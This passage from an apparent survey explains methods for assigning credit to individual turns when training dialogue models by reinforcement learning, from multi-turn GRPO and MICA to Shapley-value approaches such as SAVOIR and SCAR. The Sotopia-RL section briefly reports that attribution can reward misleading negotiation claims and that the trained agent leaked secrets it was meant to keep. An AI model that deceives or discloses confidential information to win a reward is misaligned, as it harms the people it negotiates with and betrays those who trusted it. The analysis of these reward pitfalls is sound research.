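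Adding the critic thus made a bigger difference than adding the turn rewards. The comparison is rough because some training runs collapsed, and for those Wei and colleagues used the last stable version of the model. They also tried splitting the conversations into turns and training on each one independently. With turn rewards, this averaged only 29.3%. Models trained this way often scored well on individual turns but got the final answer wrong, which is a good reason to keep the final verdict in the calculation.

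### Trying alternatives at the same point

A trainer can also tell turns apart without a critic, by sampling several alternatives to the same message. In the multi-turn version of GRPO that Wei and colleagues propose, the policy writes G alternative messages from the same history. The trainer scores each one immediately and computes

turn advantage = (turn reward − mean of the G rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the G rewards.

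The final result has its own advantage, which the trainer computes as in ordinary GRPO. In a conversation with K turns, the total credit for turn k is

credit for turn k = Σ from l = k to K−1 of α^(l−k) × (turn advantage at l) + α^(K−k) × (outcome advantage),

where α now sets how much later turns count. A message shares the credit or blame for what follows it, but not for what came before.

Suppose each of the tenant's four conversations has two messages, an opening that is either A or B and a follow-up containing the rest. (In the conversation with only B, the follow-up is just a goodbye.) An opening receives a reward of 1 if it gets a usable fact from the tenant and 0 otherwise, so the A openings have a turn advantage of +1 and the B openings −1. With α = 1, the A in the failed A+C conversation receives 1 − 0.91 = +0.09, while the reassurance after it receives −0.91. Plain GRPO would have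 given both −0.91. But the method can't separate contributions within one message, so B and C, which share the follow-up in the best conversation, both receive +1.69.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a two-turn task, in which a 7-billion-parameter model first searched and then answered.

| Training method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO, final reward only | 0% |
| GRPO, turn rewards added to the final reward | 33.5% |
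| Multi-turn GRPO, separate turn advantages | 50.1% |

With only a final reward, the model also scored zero for using the search tool. The other two methods both had access to rewards for individual turns, so the gain from 33.5% to 50.1% suggests that it matters where the trainer applies a reward, not only whether the reward exists.

Two turns are the easiest case. Sampling G alternatives at every turn except the last of a K-turn conversation produces G^(K−1) conversations, because each alternative branches again at the next turn. With G = 4, two turns produce 4 conversations, five produce 256 and ten produce 262,144. Ordinary GRPO needs only four, regardless of their length. The multi-turn version also requires every conversation in a group to have the same number of turns, but one tenant may need two questions and another six.

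Each branch also needs a reply from the asker. A simulator can answer four versions of the same message, but a real tenant can't forget the first version before reading the second. Even with a simulator, the comparison may not be exact. Zhang shows that comparing branches gives an unbiased estimate of credit if both start from the same effective state, including anything relevant that the transcript leaves out, and continue under the same rules. Zhang also recommends running identical branches several times to measure how much their results vary by chance. Researchers have compared medical questions from the same point in a consultation, but doing this at every turn of a long dialogue is rarely practical.

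### Combining long-run and immediate progress

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, avoid the branching by comparing messages at the same turn number, even if the conversations before them differ. Their method is for emotional support. A language model simulates the user, and another judges after each reply how much the user still needs in three respects: being understood, being comforted and being encouraged to act. These needs are coordinates x, y and z, and the distance from a fully supported state is

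φ = √(x² + y² + z²).

The immediate reward for a turn is the fall in that distance, r_t = φ_{t−1} − φ_t. A reward based on the distance itself did worse in their tests. It would favour a poor reply to someone already feeling better over a good reply to someone in distress.

Some messages pay off only later, so MICA also computes the long-run return,

R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

with γ = 0.95. Returns vary systematically with the turn number, whereas immediate rewards show no such trend. The trainer therefore compares each return only with returns at the same turn number, and each immediate reward with those from all turns in the group:

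advantage = ½ × (R_t − mean return at turn t) ÷ (their standard deviation) + ½ × (r_t − mean reward over all turns) ÷ (their standard deviation).

To apply this to the tenant, suppose an expert scores progress after every contribution, using the values to an informed tenant, and treat each contribution as a turn. In the A+B+C conversation, the immediate rewards are 0, 10 and 0. With γ = 1 for simplicity, the four sampled conversations give these results for A+B+C:

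| Contribution | Plain GRPO | Immediate part alone | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (question) | +1.69 | −0.54 | +0.58 |
| B (explanation) | +1.69 | +2.55 | +1.98 |
| C (reassurance) | +1.69 | −0.54 | −0.27 |

C gets a negative advantage in all three conversations that contain it. The long-run half of the formula credits A for leading to B, even though A makes no immediate progress. However, A receives −0.73 in the A+C conversation, because the return includes the helper's failure to use the answer. A critic with access to the average scores would have given A +1.5 in both conversations. As with MTPO, the question will do better once the policy has learned to follow it with an explanation.

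On EMPA, a benchmark of long emotional-support conversations, MICA scored higher than GRPO with all four models that Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained. GRPO used the same immediate rewards but added them into one total per conversation. Another baseline, a version of REINFORCE++, used each turn's immediate reward without the long-run return.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
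|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The trained scores are averages over three runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the improvement over GRPO came from keeping the immediate rewards separate, while for the other models about half came from the long-run return. MICA sampled four conversations per prompt, no more than GRPO. Training with a different judge model changed the EMPA score by at most 2.7 points.

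These results come from EMPA, which closely resembles the training because the team built its training environment from it. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On EmoBench, which tests emotional understanding with single questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% after MICA and 50.3% after GRPO. The judge models' ratings agreed on the direction in which a reply moved the user, but that is not evidence that real users would feel the same.

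Zhang, Sun and colleagues say a key limitation of their method is that it needs feedback at every turn. The method suits emotional support because a simulator can report a change of mood after each reply. For the tenant, someone would have to estimate after each message how much closer the tenant was to a sound decision, and neither the tenant's reaction nor a final verdict directly provides that estimate. An alternative is to train a separate model to split the final verdict into a score for each turn.

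## Splitting one verdict into a score for each turn

Reward decomposition turns one score for a whole conversation into a score for each turn. A model scores every turn, and training adjusts it until the scores in each conversation add up to roughly the judge's score for that conversation. The trainer can then use the model as an ordinary reward model for single replies. Nobody has to judge individual turns, so a survey after a call can supply the data.

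### Turn scores that add up

The trainer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

loss(θ) = average over conversations of (session score − Σ_t f_θ(h_t, m_t))²,

where f_θ(h_t, m_t) is the score the model gives message m_t after history h_t. This is a least-squares fit.

The simplest version ignores the history and gives each contribution one fixed score. For the tenant's four conversations, the trainer chooses a, b and c to minimise

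(10 − a − b − c)² + (2 − b − c)² + (2 − b)² + (0 − a − c)².

The best fit gives A 5.33, B 4.67 and C −2.67.

| Conversation | Actual score | Sum of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 10 | 7.33 |
| B+C | 2 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 4.67 |
| A+C | 0 | 2.67 |

A and B are worth 10 only together, but a sum must give each the same credit whether or not the other is present. The fit therefore scores the full conversation too low and B alone too high. C did no harm, but it gets a negative score because that reduces the error in the total for A+C.

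The error can also favour C. If the trainer had only three conversations, A+B+C (10), B (2) and A (0), scores of 0 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C would fit perfectly, and C, the reassurance, would get the credit for the combination of A and B. More data helps only up to a point. Even if all eight possible sets of contributions were equally common, the best fit would be 3 for A, 5 for B and −1 for C.

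Real reward models read the history, so they can score an explanation higher once the tenant has supplied the date. That removes the misfit but leaves too much freedom. Each of these three splits reproduces all four session scores exactly, provided that B as an opening gets 2 and C after B gets 0:

| Turn | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as an opening | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B after A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
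| C after A and B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C after A | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The loss is zero for every split, so it gives the trainer no reason to choose one over another. The choice matters a great deal if the trainer then rewards each reply only with its own score, as the methods below do. Under Split 1, the policy would learn to skip the question, because opening B scores 2 and opening A scores 0. This happens even though Split 1 seems the most natural, since it gives the points to the turn at which the tenant's position improved. Under Split 2, the policy would learn to ask and then explain. Under Split 3, it would again learn to skip the question, and the reassurance would get the 10 points.

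Human satisfaction also depends on more than the sum of the turns. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that users were most satisfied when a conversation started poorly but became very stable, and that satisfaction dropped sharply when a conversation was both slow and erratic. A model that scores each turn independently would miss such effects.

### GELI: facial expressions as a guide

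One way to choose among the possible splits is to add evidence about individual turns. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used the listener's face. Their method, GELI, minimises

λ × (decomposition loss) + (1 − λ) × average of (expression − turn score)²,

where "expression" is 1 if an image classifier finds a positive facial expression in response to the turn, and 0 otherwise. The reward model itself reads only text, so it has to learn which kinds of message tend to please a listener.

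The data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations averaging 31 minutes. After each conversation, participants reported how positive or negative they had felt. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of splitting that score. RUDDER credits a turn with the change in the predicted final score, much as a critic does, while IRCR spreads the score evenly. Randomized return decomposition (RRD) is the least-squares method above, but it estimates each sum from a random sample of turns to save computation.

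Predicting the average score for every conversation gave a squared error of 245. RUDDER and IRCR did worse, with errors of 286 and 394. RRD reduced the error to 172, and GELI, which adds the facial expressions to RRD, reduced it to 177. Even RRD therefore left most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

The team then trained Llama 2 with each reward model and asked crowd workers which replies met various criteria. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a reply met each criterion.

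| Source of the reply | Positive feelings | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no further training | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained on RRD alone | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on facial expressions alone | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained on GELI | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |
| The real person in the conversation | 16.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |

Training on RRD alone made the model worse on all eight criteria. Lee and colleagues found that RRD's turn scores stayed close to their mean, with a variance of 0.023 compared with 0.078 for GELI. A conversation in CANDOR has about 160 turns, so a scoring model can probably get near the total by giving almost every turn the same small score, which gives the policy very little to learn from.

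GELI did best on six of the eight criteria, but each result comes from a single training run. The last row of the table also shows that raters preferred plain Llama 2 to the human participants, whose transcribed speech is full of "um" and "uh huh". The raters may have been judging how a reply reads on the page more than how it would feel in a conversation.

### A language model divides the score

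GELI needs a hand-written rule for converting expressions into rewards. Its successor, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), replaces that rule with OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, without training it further. The researchers give o3-mini the full transcript and the session score, and ask it to divide the score among one speaker's utterances. Each amount can be positive, negative or zero, and the amounts add up to the session score. A small reward model of about 400 million parameters then learns to predict these amounts from the text. One version of the prompt also describes the listener's voice, gaze and facial expression in words.

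Zhang notes that older reinforcement learning had no direct equivalent of a critic that can evaluate a situation in natural language. Such a critic helps here because it uses knowledge from outside the scored conversations. Least squares needs enough data to detect that "mhm" contributes less than a sincere compliment, whereas o3-mini can make that distinction in the first conversation it is given.

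The turn scores added up much closer to the conversation totals than before, with a squared error of about 25 for both versions. This is weak evidence that the splits were right, because an equal split would have added up perfectly for any conversation whose total o3-mini had been told.

The human evaluations are more informative. Crowd workers again judged the trained Llama 2's replies, on CANDOR and on ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations between people.

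| Training | CANDOR: talk again | CANDOR: makes sense | ESConv: talk again | ESConv: makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 94.3 | 17.1 | 92.0 |
| GELI | 23.3 | 87.0 | 31.1 | 92.0 |
| o3-mini, text only | 20.0 | 93.7 | 31.1 | 83.0 |
| o3-mini, text and non-verbal cues | 21.3 | 94.7 | 39.9 | 77.0 |

On CANDOR, one or the other of the o3-mini versions led on six of nine criteria, often narrowly. GELI led on emotional connection, positive feelings and willingness to talk again. The language model did about as well as the hand-written rule, without the work of designing one.

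The ESConv results are more worrying for someone like the tenant. The version with non-verbal cues more than doubled the share of replies that made people want to talk again, but the share that made sense fell from 92% to 77%. Training used a session score that measured how good the conversation had felt, so an accurate split of that score will favour messages that feel good.

The text-only version also missed much of how listeners reacted. Its reward model did not score turns higher when the listener responded with a positive expression (a difference of −0.001, compared with 0.012 for the version with cues and 0.063 for GELI). In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the other had finished college. When given only the words, o3-mini treated the question as neutral or slightly friendly, but it gave a clearly negative score once the listener's reactions were included.

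### Sotopia-RL: credit for a social result

In both versions of the o3-mini method, the turn scores are supposed to add up to the session score. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, dropped this condition. They worked with simulated role-plays in which two agents pursue private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how far an agent reached its goal. It then reads the finished conversation and gives every utterance a number between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The reward is

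reward of an utterance = goal score × contribution.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that point, and GRPO trains the policy on one utterance at a time.

Suppose GPT-4o rated the contributions in the tenant's best conversation at 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0.1 for C. The rewards would be 9, 10 and 1. In the A+C conversation, which scored 0, every reward would be 0. At the opening, the reward model has no information about which of the two conversations will follow, so its best prediction for A is the average, 4.5. B as an opening would get at most 2. Because GPT-4o rates with hindsight, the question gets credit for what it made possible, even though the policy trains on single messages.

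Yu and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the goal score on a set of 14 hard scenarios.

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (imitation of GPT-4o only) | 6.76 |
| The full goal score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| The full goal score for one chosen utterance | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the goal score | 6.74 |
| Independent contributions between 0 and 1 | 7.21 |
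| Independent contributions, also rated for relationships and knowledge | 7.81 |

Requiring the shares to add up to the conversation's score brought no improvement over imitation. Yu and colleagues think the language model judges better with fewer restrictions. A fixed total also makes each message's share depend on how useful the others were. In a conversation that scores 10, five equally useful messages would get 2 each, while a single useful message among four empty ones would get all 10. Independent ratings avoid this, but they may not add up to the conversation's score. The tenant's three contributions would earn 20 points in a conversation that scored 10, so anyone who used the ratings for payment would have to scale them down.

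Hindsight mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o rated each utterance from the preceding conversation alone, the trained policy scored 6.69, slightly below imitation. The choice of language model mattered less, since weaker models' ratings correlated above 0.7 with each other and with GPT-4o's.

The gains were smaller when people judged the conversations. Including relationships and knowledge in the training reward raised the average score given by GPT-4o from 7.21 to 7.81, but the average given by human raters rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. The raters assessed 28 conversations per model, too few to tell whether a difference that small is real. Compared with an earlier training method (Sotopia-π), the human score was 0.48 higher and GPT-4o's was 0.97 higher. The improvement also appeared with five different models as judges, but language models may share biases that people don't have. For example,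 the trained agent wrote about twice as many words per utterance as the imitation model, which could have raised the automatic scores more than the human ones.

An attribution that is accurate by this standard can still reward the wrong behaviour. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim may help an agent get a better deal in a negotiation. If the goal score reflects the deal, an accurate attribution gives the claim credit. On the full set of scenarios, the trained agent also revealed more of the secrets it was supposed to keep, and its score on that measure fell from −0.09 to −0.61 on a scale from −10 to 0.

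### When the split requires expertise

A general language model largely has the social knowledge needed to judge what made a chat pleasant, but judging what helped the tenant requires legal knowledge. Suppose the deadline for the claim has passed, no one in the conversation mentions it, and the delighted tenant gives the conversation 8 out of 10. A language model that lacks information about the deadline would probably give B most of the credit, because the conversation contains a clear explanation followed by thanks.

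A model that does know about the deadline could mark B down. But if the scores have to add up to 8, it must then give the points to A or C, which didn't help the tenant either. Decomposition doesn't correct the verdict, so any bias in the asker's reaction passes into the turn scores. If the model rated each contribution independently, it could score all three close to zero, but the reward would then come almost entirely from the model's own legal judgement rather than the tenant's 8.

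*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* acknowledges that a language model's training data may lack the knowledge needed in unfamiliar fields, and that small changes to the prompt's wording can change the turn scores significantly.

One remedy is to supply the missing knowledge. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) includes, as a baseline for maths tutoring, a language model that is given the problem and its solution and divides one point among the tutor's utterances. That works when a solution exists before the conversation starts. In the tenant's case, a lawyer would have to write the solution, and would first need the date that only contribution A reveals.

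### How accurate are the attributions?

In Yu and colleagues' study, four people also rated the utterances in 20 conversations. The correlations between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, and those between the people's own ratings ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. The agreement is good, but it doesn't show whether the highly rated utterances caused the result, because people and GPT-4o read the same transcript and could make the same mistake.

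Agreement was weaker in a broader comparison. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asked 32 language models to rate each party's responsibility or blame in a scenario on a four-level scale. On average, the models chose the same level as people in 43% of cases for responsibility and 40% for blame. They did little better at ranking the parties within a scenario, with average correlations of 0.35 and 0.40.

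The most direct tests use failed runs of AI agents. A language model reads the transcript and has to name the earliest step whose error led to the wrong final answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of such transcripts, and found that the methods of the time named the right step in about 4% to 26% of cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much newer models. The short transcripts averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

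| Model | Right step, short | Right step, long | Right agent, short | Right agent, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

These models do far better than random guessing, which would pick the right step about 11% of the time with 9 steps and 3% with 29. They still name the wrong step about half the time in short transcripts and most of the time in long ones. The ranking of the models means little, because one long transcript could shift a score by 3.6 points. That figure assumes 63 short and 28 long transcripts, which is consistent with the reported percentages.

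Exact matching may also be too strict. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several defensible answers and also grades the model's stated reasons. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports an additional score that accepts answers within a fixed distance of the right step. Either change would be more lenient toward a model that picks the message just before the decisive one, but a trainer who rewards individual messages would still reward the wrong one.

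Part of the problem may be that prompting fails to draw out information the model already has. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to find the failing step from a model's internal activations. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, step-by-step prompting found the right step in 12.7% of short transcripts and none of the long ones, while the probe found it in 47.6% and 28.6%. The team also adjusted the model's attention during use to give more influence to steps it already attended to, which raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30.2% and 10.7%. However, the probes learned from transcripts in which people had marked the failing step, and the team tested them only on small open models. Training a probe for legal advice would first require experts to label many conversations.

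Tracing where information came from is easier. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement back through earlier turns and includes a benchmark of 685 conversations with known sources. In the tenant's case, such a trace could link the explanation in B to the date that A elicited. It would show that B used the date, but not how valuable the date was, and it would link an incorrect explanation to the date just as readily.

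Finding a cause requires changing something and observing the result. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, calls attribution by a language model "correlational and unreliable" and instead changes one step of an agent's run, lets the same agent continue from there, and measures how the distribution of results shifts. This method correctly identified the decisive step in artificial examples with known causes. Shah also observes that an agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out, so the most conspicuous step is a poor guess at the cause.

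*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a simpler test. It generates several corrected versions of a step and reruns everything that follows each one. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. In the tenant's A+C conversation, replacing the reassurance with an explanation would raise the value from 0 to 10, so C would count as responsible. CausalFlow uses an automatic verifier to recognise success, but the tenant's case would need a judge who knows the law.

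## Credit by removing a contribution: leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest way to test whether a contribution mattered is to remove it and value what is left. Leave-one-out credit is the difference:

leave-one-out credit of i = v(N) − v(N without i).

Here N is the full set of contributions, and v(S) is the value of a dialogue that contains only the contributions in S. The tenant's dialogue is worth 10. Without the question about the deposit (A) it is worth 2, without the explanation of the claim (B) it is worth 0, and without the reassurance (C) it is still worth 10. So A gets 8, B gets 10 and C gets 0.

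These credits add up to 18, although the dialogue produced only 10. Most of the value requires both A and B, so removing either one destroys it, and the rule counts it twice.

Crediting each contribution with what it added when it arrived avoids the double counting. In the order A, B, C, the credits are 0, 10 and 0. They add up to 10, but A, the clarifying question, gets 0 because nobody had used the answer yet. The helper who asked it earns nothing unless somebody corrects the credit later. The credits also depend on the order. If B had come first, it would have earned 2 and A would have earned 8.

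The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 0 |

For n contributions, the formula is

φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

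The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to S.

As *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains, the attraction of the Shapley value is that it is the only division that meets certain conditions of fairness. The usual list has four:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to what the whole dialogue gained, here 10. Leave-one-out credit fails this.
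- **Symmetry:** two contributions that add the same amount to every set get the same credit. Credit on arrival fails this. If two contributions are worth 10 together and nothing apart, the later one gets everything.
- **Null player:** a contribution that adds nothing to any set gets nothing. An equal split fails this, because it gives C 3.33.
- **Additivity:** if the value is the sum of two parts, such as money recovered and peace with the landlord, the credit for the whole is the sum of the credits for each part.

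### Fair shares and useful training signals

A fair division doesn't always make a good training signal. Suppose the trainer rewards each message only with its own credit, and the policy can either open with A and then explain the claim, or open with B and stop. Opening with B earns 2 under all three rules. Opening with A earns 0 under credit on arrival, 4 under Shapley and 8 under leave-one-out, so the policy learns to skip the question under the first rule and to ask it under the other two.

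Suppose the explanation, B, were worth 4 alone instead of 2. A's Shapley value would fall to 3, because more of the 10 would go to B. The policy would then open with B and produce a dialogue worth 4 instead of 10. Leave-one-out would still favour A, the question, by 6 to 4, but it would fail too if B alone were worth more than 5.

The trainer can avoid this by crediting each message with its own share plus the shares of everything after it. Shapley values then work well because they add up to the value of the dialogue. Leave-one-out credits can mislead because their total also depends on the number of contributions. Suppose three contributions are worth 10 together and nothing if any is missing. Each gets a credit of 10, for a total of 30. Two such contributions worth 12 together would total only 24, so the policy would learn to prefer the longer dialogue, even though it is worse.

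Leave-one-out can be used more soundly in training as a baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a pair of models in which a "thinker" writes notes and a "solver" answers. The trainer also has the solver answer without the notes, and subtracts that result from the joint one. The subtracted result doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote, so it serves as a baseline, like the group mean in GRPO, and the credits don't need to add up to a particular total. Merely deleting A from the tenant's transcript wouldn't produce such a baseline, because the wording of B depends on what A revealed.

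The rules also differ when a contribution is repeated. Suppose a second helper copies the explanation. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both 0. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "mutual masking". The Shapley value gives each copy 2.33 and raises A's credit to 5.33. The original author now gets some credit, but so does the copier, who would get none under credit on arrival.

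Splitting the credit for repetition can help in training. Chen, Liang and colleagues treat eight sampled solutions to a maths problem as a team whose value grows with the variety of its correct solutions. Solutions that take the same approach share the credit for it, so an unusual correct approach gets more credit. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 46.9%, 8 points higher than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) uses Shapley credit to train a group of models on an auditing task, splitting the credit for a shared finding and penalizing each model for its own wrong claims. However, a large penalty also suppressed correct findings.

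### SAVOIR: what a set of utterances makes possible

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, applied Shapley values to the simulated role-plays that Sotopia-RL used. The contributions are one speaker's utterances in a finished conversation. To value a set S, the method

1. keeps only the utterances in S, each with the partner's reply to it;
2. has language models play both parts from there to the end of the conversation, twice;
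3. scores each completed conversation for goal achievement (weight 0.5), relationship (0.3) and knowledge gained (0.2), and takes the average as v(S).

The value of a set is therefore its expected future result, which changes the credits considerably. Suppose the simulated helper explains the claim half the time if the explanation is missing, but never asks about the deposit. A alone is now worth 5 instead of 0, because half the continuations use the tenant's answer. The empty set is worth 1, B alone 2, and A and B together 10, while C still makes no difference. The Shapley values are 6 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 9, the improvement over the simulated helper's expected result from the tenant's opening message alone.

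The question now gets more credit than the explanation, because the helper would often have explained the claim anyway. If the helper always did so, A would get 8 and B nothing. That is reasonable in training, since there is no need to reinforce what the policy already does. But it would be a strange rule for paying people, who would get nothing for writing the explanation just because a simulated colleague could have written it.

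Sixteen utterances have 65,536 possible subsets, too many to simulate. Feng and colleagues therefore sample some of them and use KernelSHAP, a method that finds approximate Shapley values by minimising

Σ over sampled sets S of w(S) × (v(S) − v(∅) − sum of the credits in S)²,

where, for a set of s utterances out of n,

w(S) = (n − 1) ÷ [(number of sets of size s) × s × (n − s)].

This is the least-squares fit from reward decomposition with different weights. The empty set and the full dialogue get infinite weight, so the credits must match their values exactly. Among the other sets, the smallest and largest get the most weight. In a dialogue of 16 utterances, a set of one has about 3,400 times the weight of a set of eight. Fitting the tenant's eight original values with equal weights gave credits of 3, 5 and −1. The new weights give the Shapley values of 4, 6 and 0.

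The method samples 12n + 2 sets for n utterances, up to 200. For 16 utterances, this gives 194 sets and 388 simulated continuations, although the paper reports 98 sets. A reward model then learns to predict the credits, so training the policy requires no further Shapley calculations.

Before that, the method rescales the credits in each conversation to run from 0 to 10. In the paper's example, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia's four utterances raise the expected score from 5 to 8, and their Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 add up to that rise of 3. After rescaling, the values are 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0, which add up to 15, so they no longer satisfy efficiency. They also can't be compared between conversations, because the utterance with the lowest value gets 0 even if it helped, and the one with the highest value gets 10 even if it only did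 less damage than the rest.

The table shows how well the trained 7-billion-parameter models reached their goals, on a scale from 0 to 10. Feng and colleagues supplied the scores for both methods.

| Test | Sotopia-RL | SAVOIR |
|---|---|---|
| Hard scenarios, GPT-4o as partner | 6.68 | 7.18 |
| Hard scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partner | 6.54 | 6.64 |
| Hard scenarios, model playing both parts | 7.81 | 7.93 |
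| All scenarios, GPT-4o as partner | 8.31 | 8.42 |
| All scenarios, model playing both parts | 7.80 | 8.43 |

SAVOIR is ahead in every row, but the largest gain on the hard scenarios depends on a rerun of Sotopia-RL. Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL on that test, which would reduce the gain from 0.50 to 0.01. The advantage against Claude is also small.

Feng and colleagues also tested the two ingredients separately. Simulated futures alone gave 6.89, and Shapley values alone gave 6.96. The second figure is hard to interpret because, according to the paper, that version valued every set of utterances at the final score of the full conversation. Adding an utterance to a set would then never change the set's value, and every utterance would receive the same credit. The experiment must therefore have differed from the paper's description.

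Human judgements give more direct support. Five expert annotators compared the credits the two reward models gave in the 14 hard scenarios. They found SAVOIR's credits fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7%, with moderate agreement between annotators. But the annotators, too, could only judge which utterances seemed important.

The benefit may not come from strict fairness, since SAVOIR's rescaled credits don't sum to the total reward, and neither did the independent ratings that worked best in Sotopia-RL.

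### SCAR: dividing credit within one reply

A helper might explain the claim and reassure the tenant in the same message. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward for a single reply among its words, phrases or sentences. To value a set of these pieces, it replaces all the others with blank spaces and scores what remains with an ordinary reward model. To limit the number of combinations, it groups neighbouring pieces and, while examining the pieces within one group, keeps or removes each of the other groups as a whole. This approximation, the Owen value, reduces the number of evaluations for n pieces from 2ⁿ to roughly n².

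In an example from film reviews, where the reward model favours positive reviews, the phrase "disturbing to sit through" got negative credit and "powerful and moving" got positive credit. Another method, which divides the reward according to the reward model's attention, put most of it near the final full stop and could not give negative credit.

| Average reward after training | Whole reward at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
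|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better text, but language models acting as judges also preferred text from policies trained with SCAR to text from policies trained with the whole reward at the end, in 61.2% of summary comparisons and 56.3% of instruction comparisons. The policies were small and old, ranging from GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter model.

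Cao and colleagues prove that replacing the final reward with its Shapley shares doesn't change which policy is best, because the shares add up to the same total. The result also holds for a dialogue if the trainer adds up the rewards of all later turns, but it wouldn't hold for SAVOIR's rescaled credits. In a dialogue, Shapley shares can also separate contributions within one message.

Scoring text with gaps carries over less well to dialogue. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model must be able to score partial text meaningfully, and that ideally the policy would fill the gaps with new text before scoring. Gaps are a more serious problem in a dialogue because somebody else replied to the missing text.

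### Deleting a turn or replaying the dialogue

The tenant's table gives the value of a dialogue without A, but a trainer would have to produce that dialogue before anyone could value it. How the trainer produces it can change A's credit from 0 to 10.

| How the trainer removes A | Value of what is left | Credit for A |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the question but keep the tenant's answer | 10 | 0 |
| Delete the question and answer but keep B's original text | 0 | 10 |
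| Replay from the opening; the helper explains the claim without the date | 2 | 8 |
| Replay from the opening; the helper asks about the deposit one turn later | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the date is still in the transcript, so the question looks unnecessary. In the second, the explanation relies on a date that nobody has mentioned, and a careful judge might give it nothing. Both rows use edited transcripts of conversations that nobody would have had. A replay lets the participants respond to the change, so its result estimates what would have happened. The result in the last row is therefore legitimate, because if the helper would have asked anyway, asking one turn earlier made little difference.

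SAVOIR combines the two procedures, using an edited transcript for the history and a replay for everything after it. The edited history may contain a reply to an offer that was removed.

*The Replay Gap* (2026) tested how far a replay departs from the original by swapping the model running an AI agent partway through a task. After an early swap, 74% to 77% of runs took a different action at the very next step. Some of these differences were due to chance, since 6% to 35% of runs diverged at that step even without a swap. An evaluator who kept the old transcript after an early swap would have judged 92% to 97% of the later decisions in situations that never arose.

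Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that the error from deleting a message doesn't shrink with more samples. The error shifts the credit of every alternative at one point in the conversation by the same amount, so the trainer can still rank different versions of A. But dividing a reward requires comparing A with B, and that comparison becomes unreliable because the shift varies from point to point.

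Their own method, C3, returns to the point before a message and samples several alternatives to it from the policy. The other participants then finish the conversation from each alternative:

credit of an alternative = its average final result − average final result of the other alternatives.

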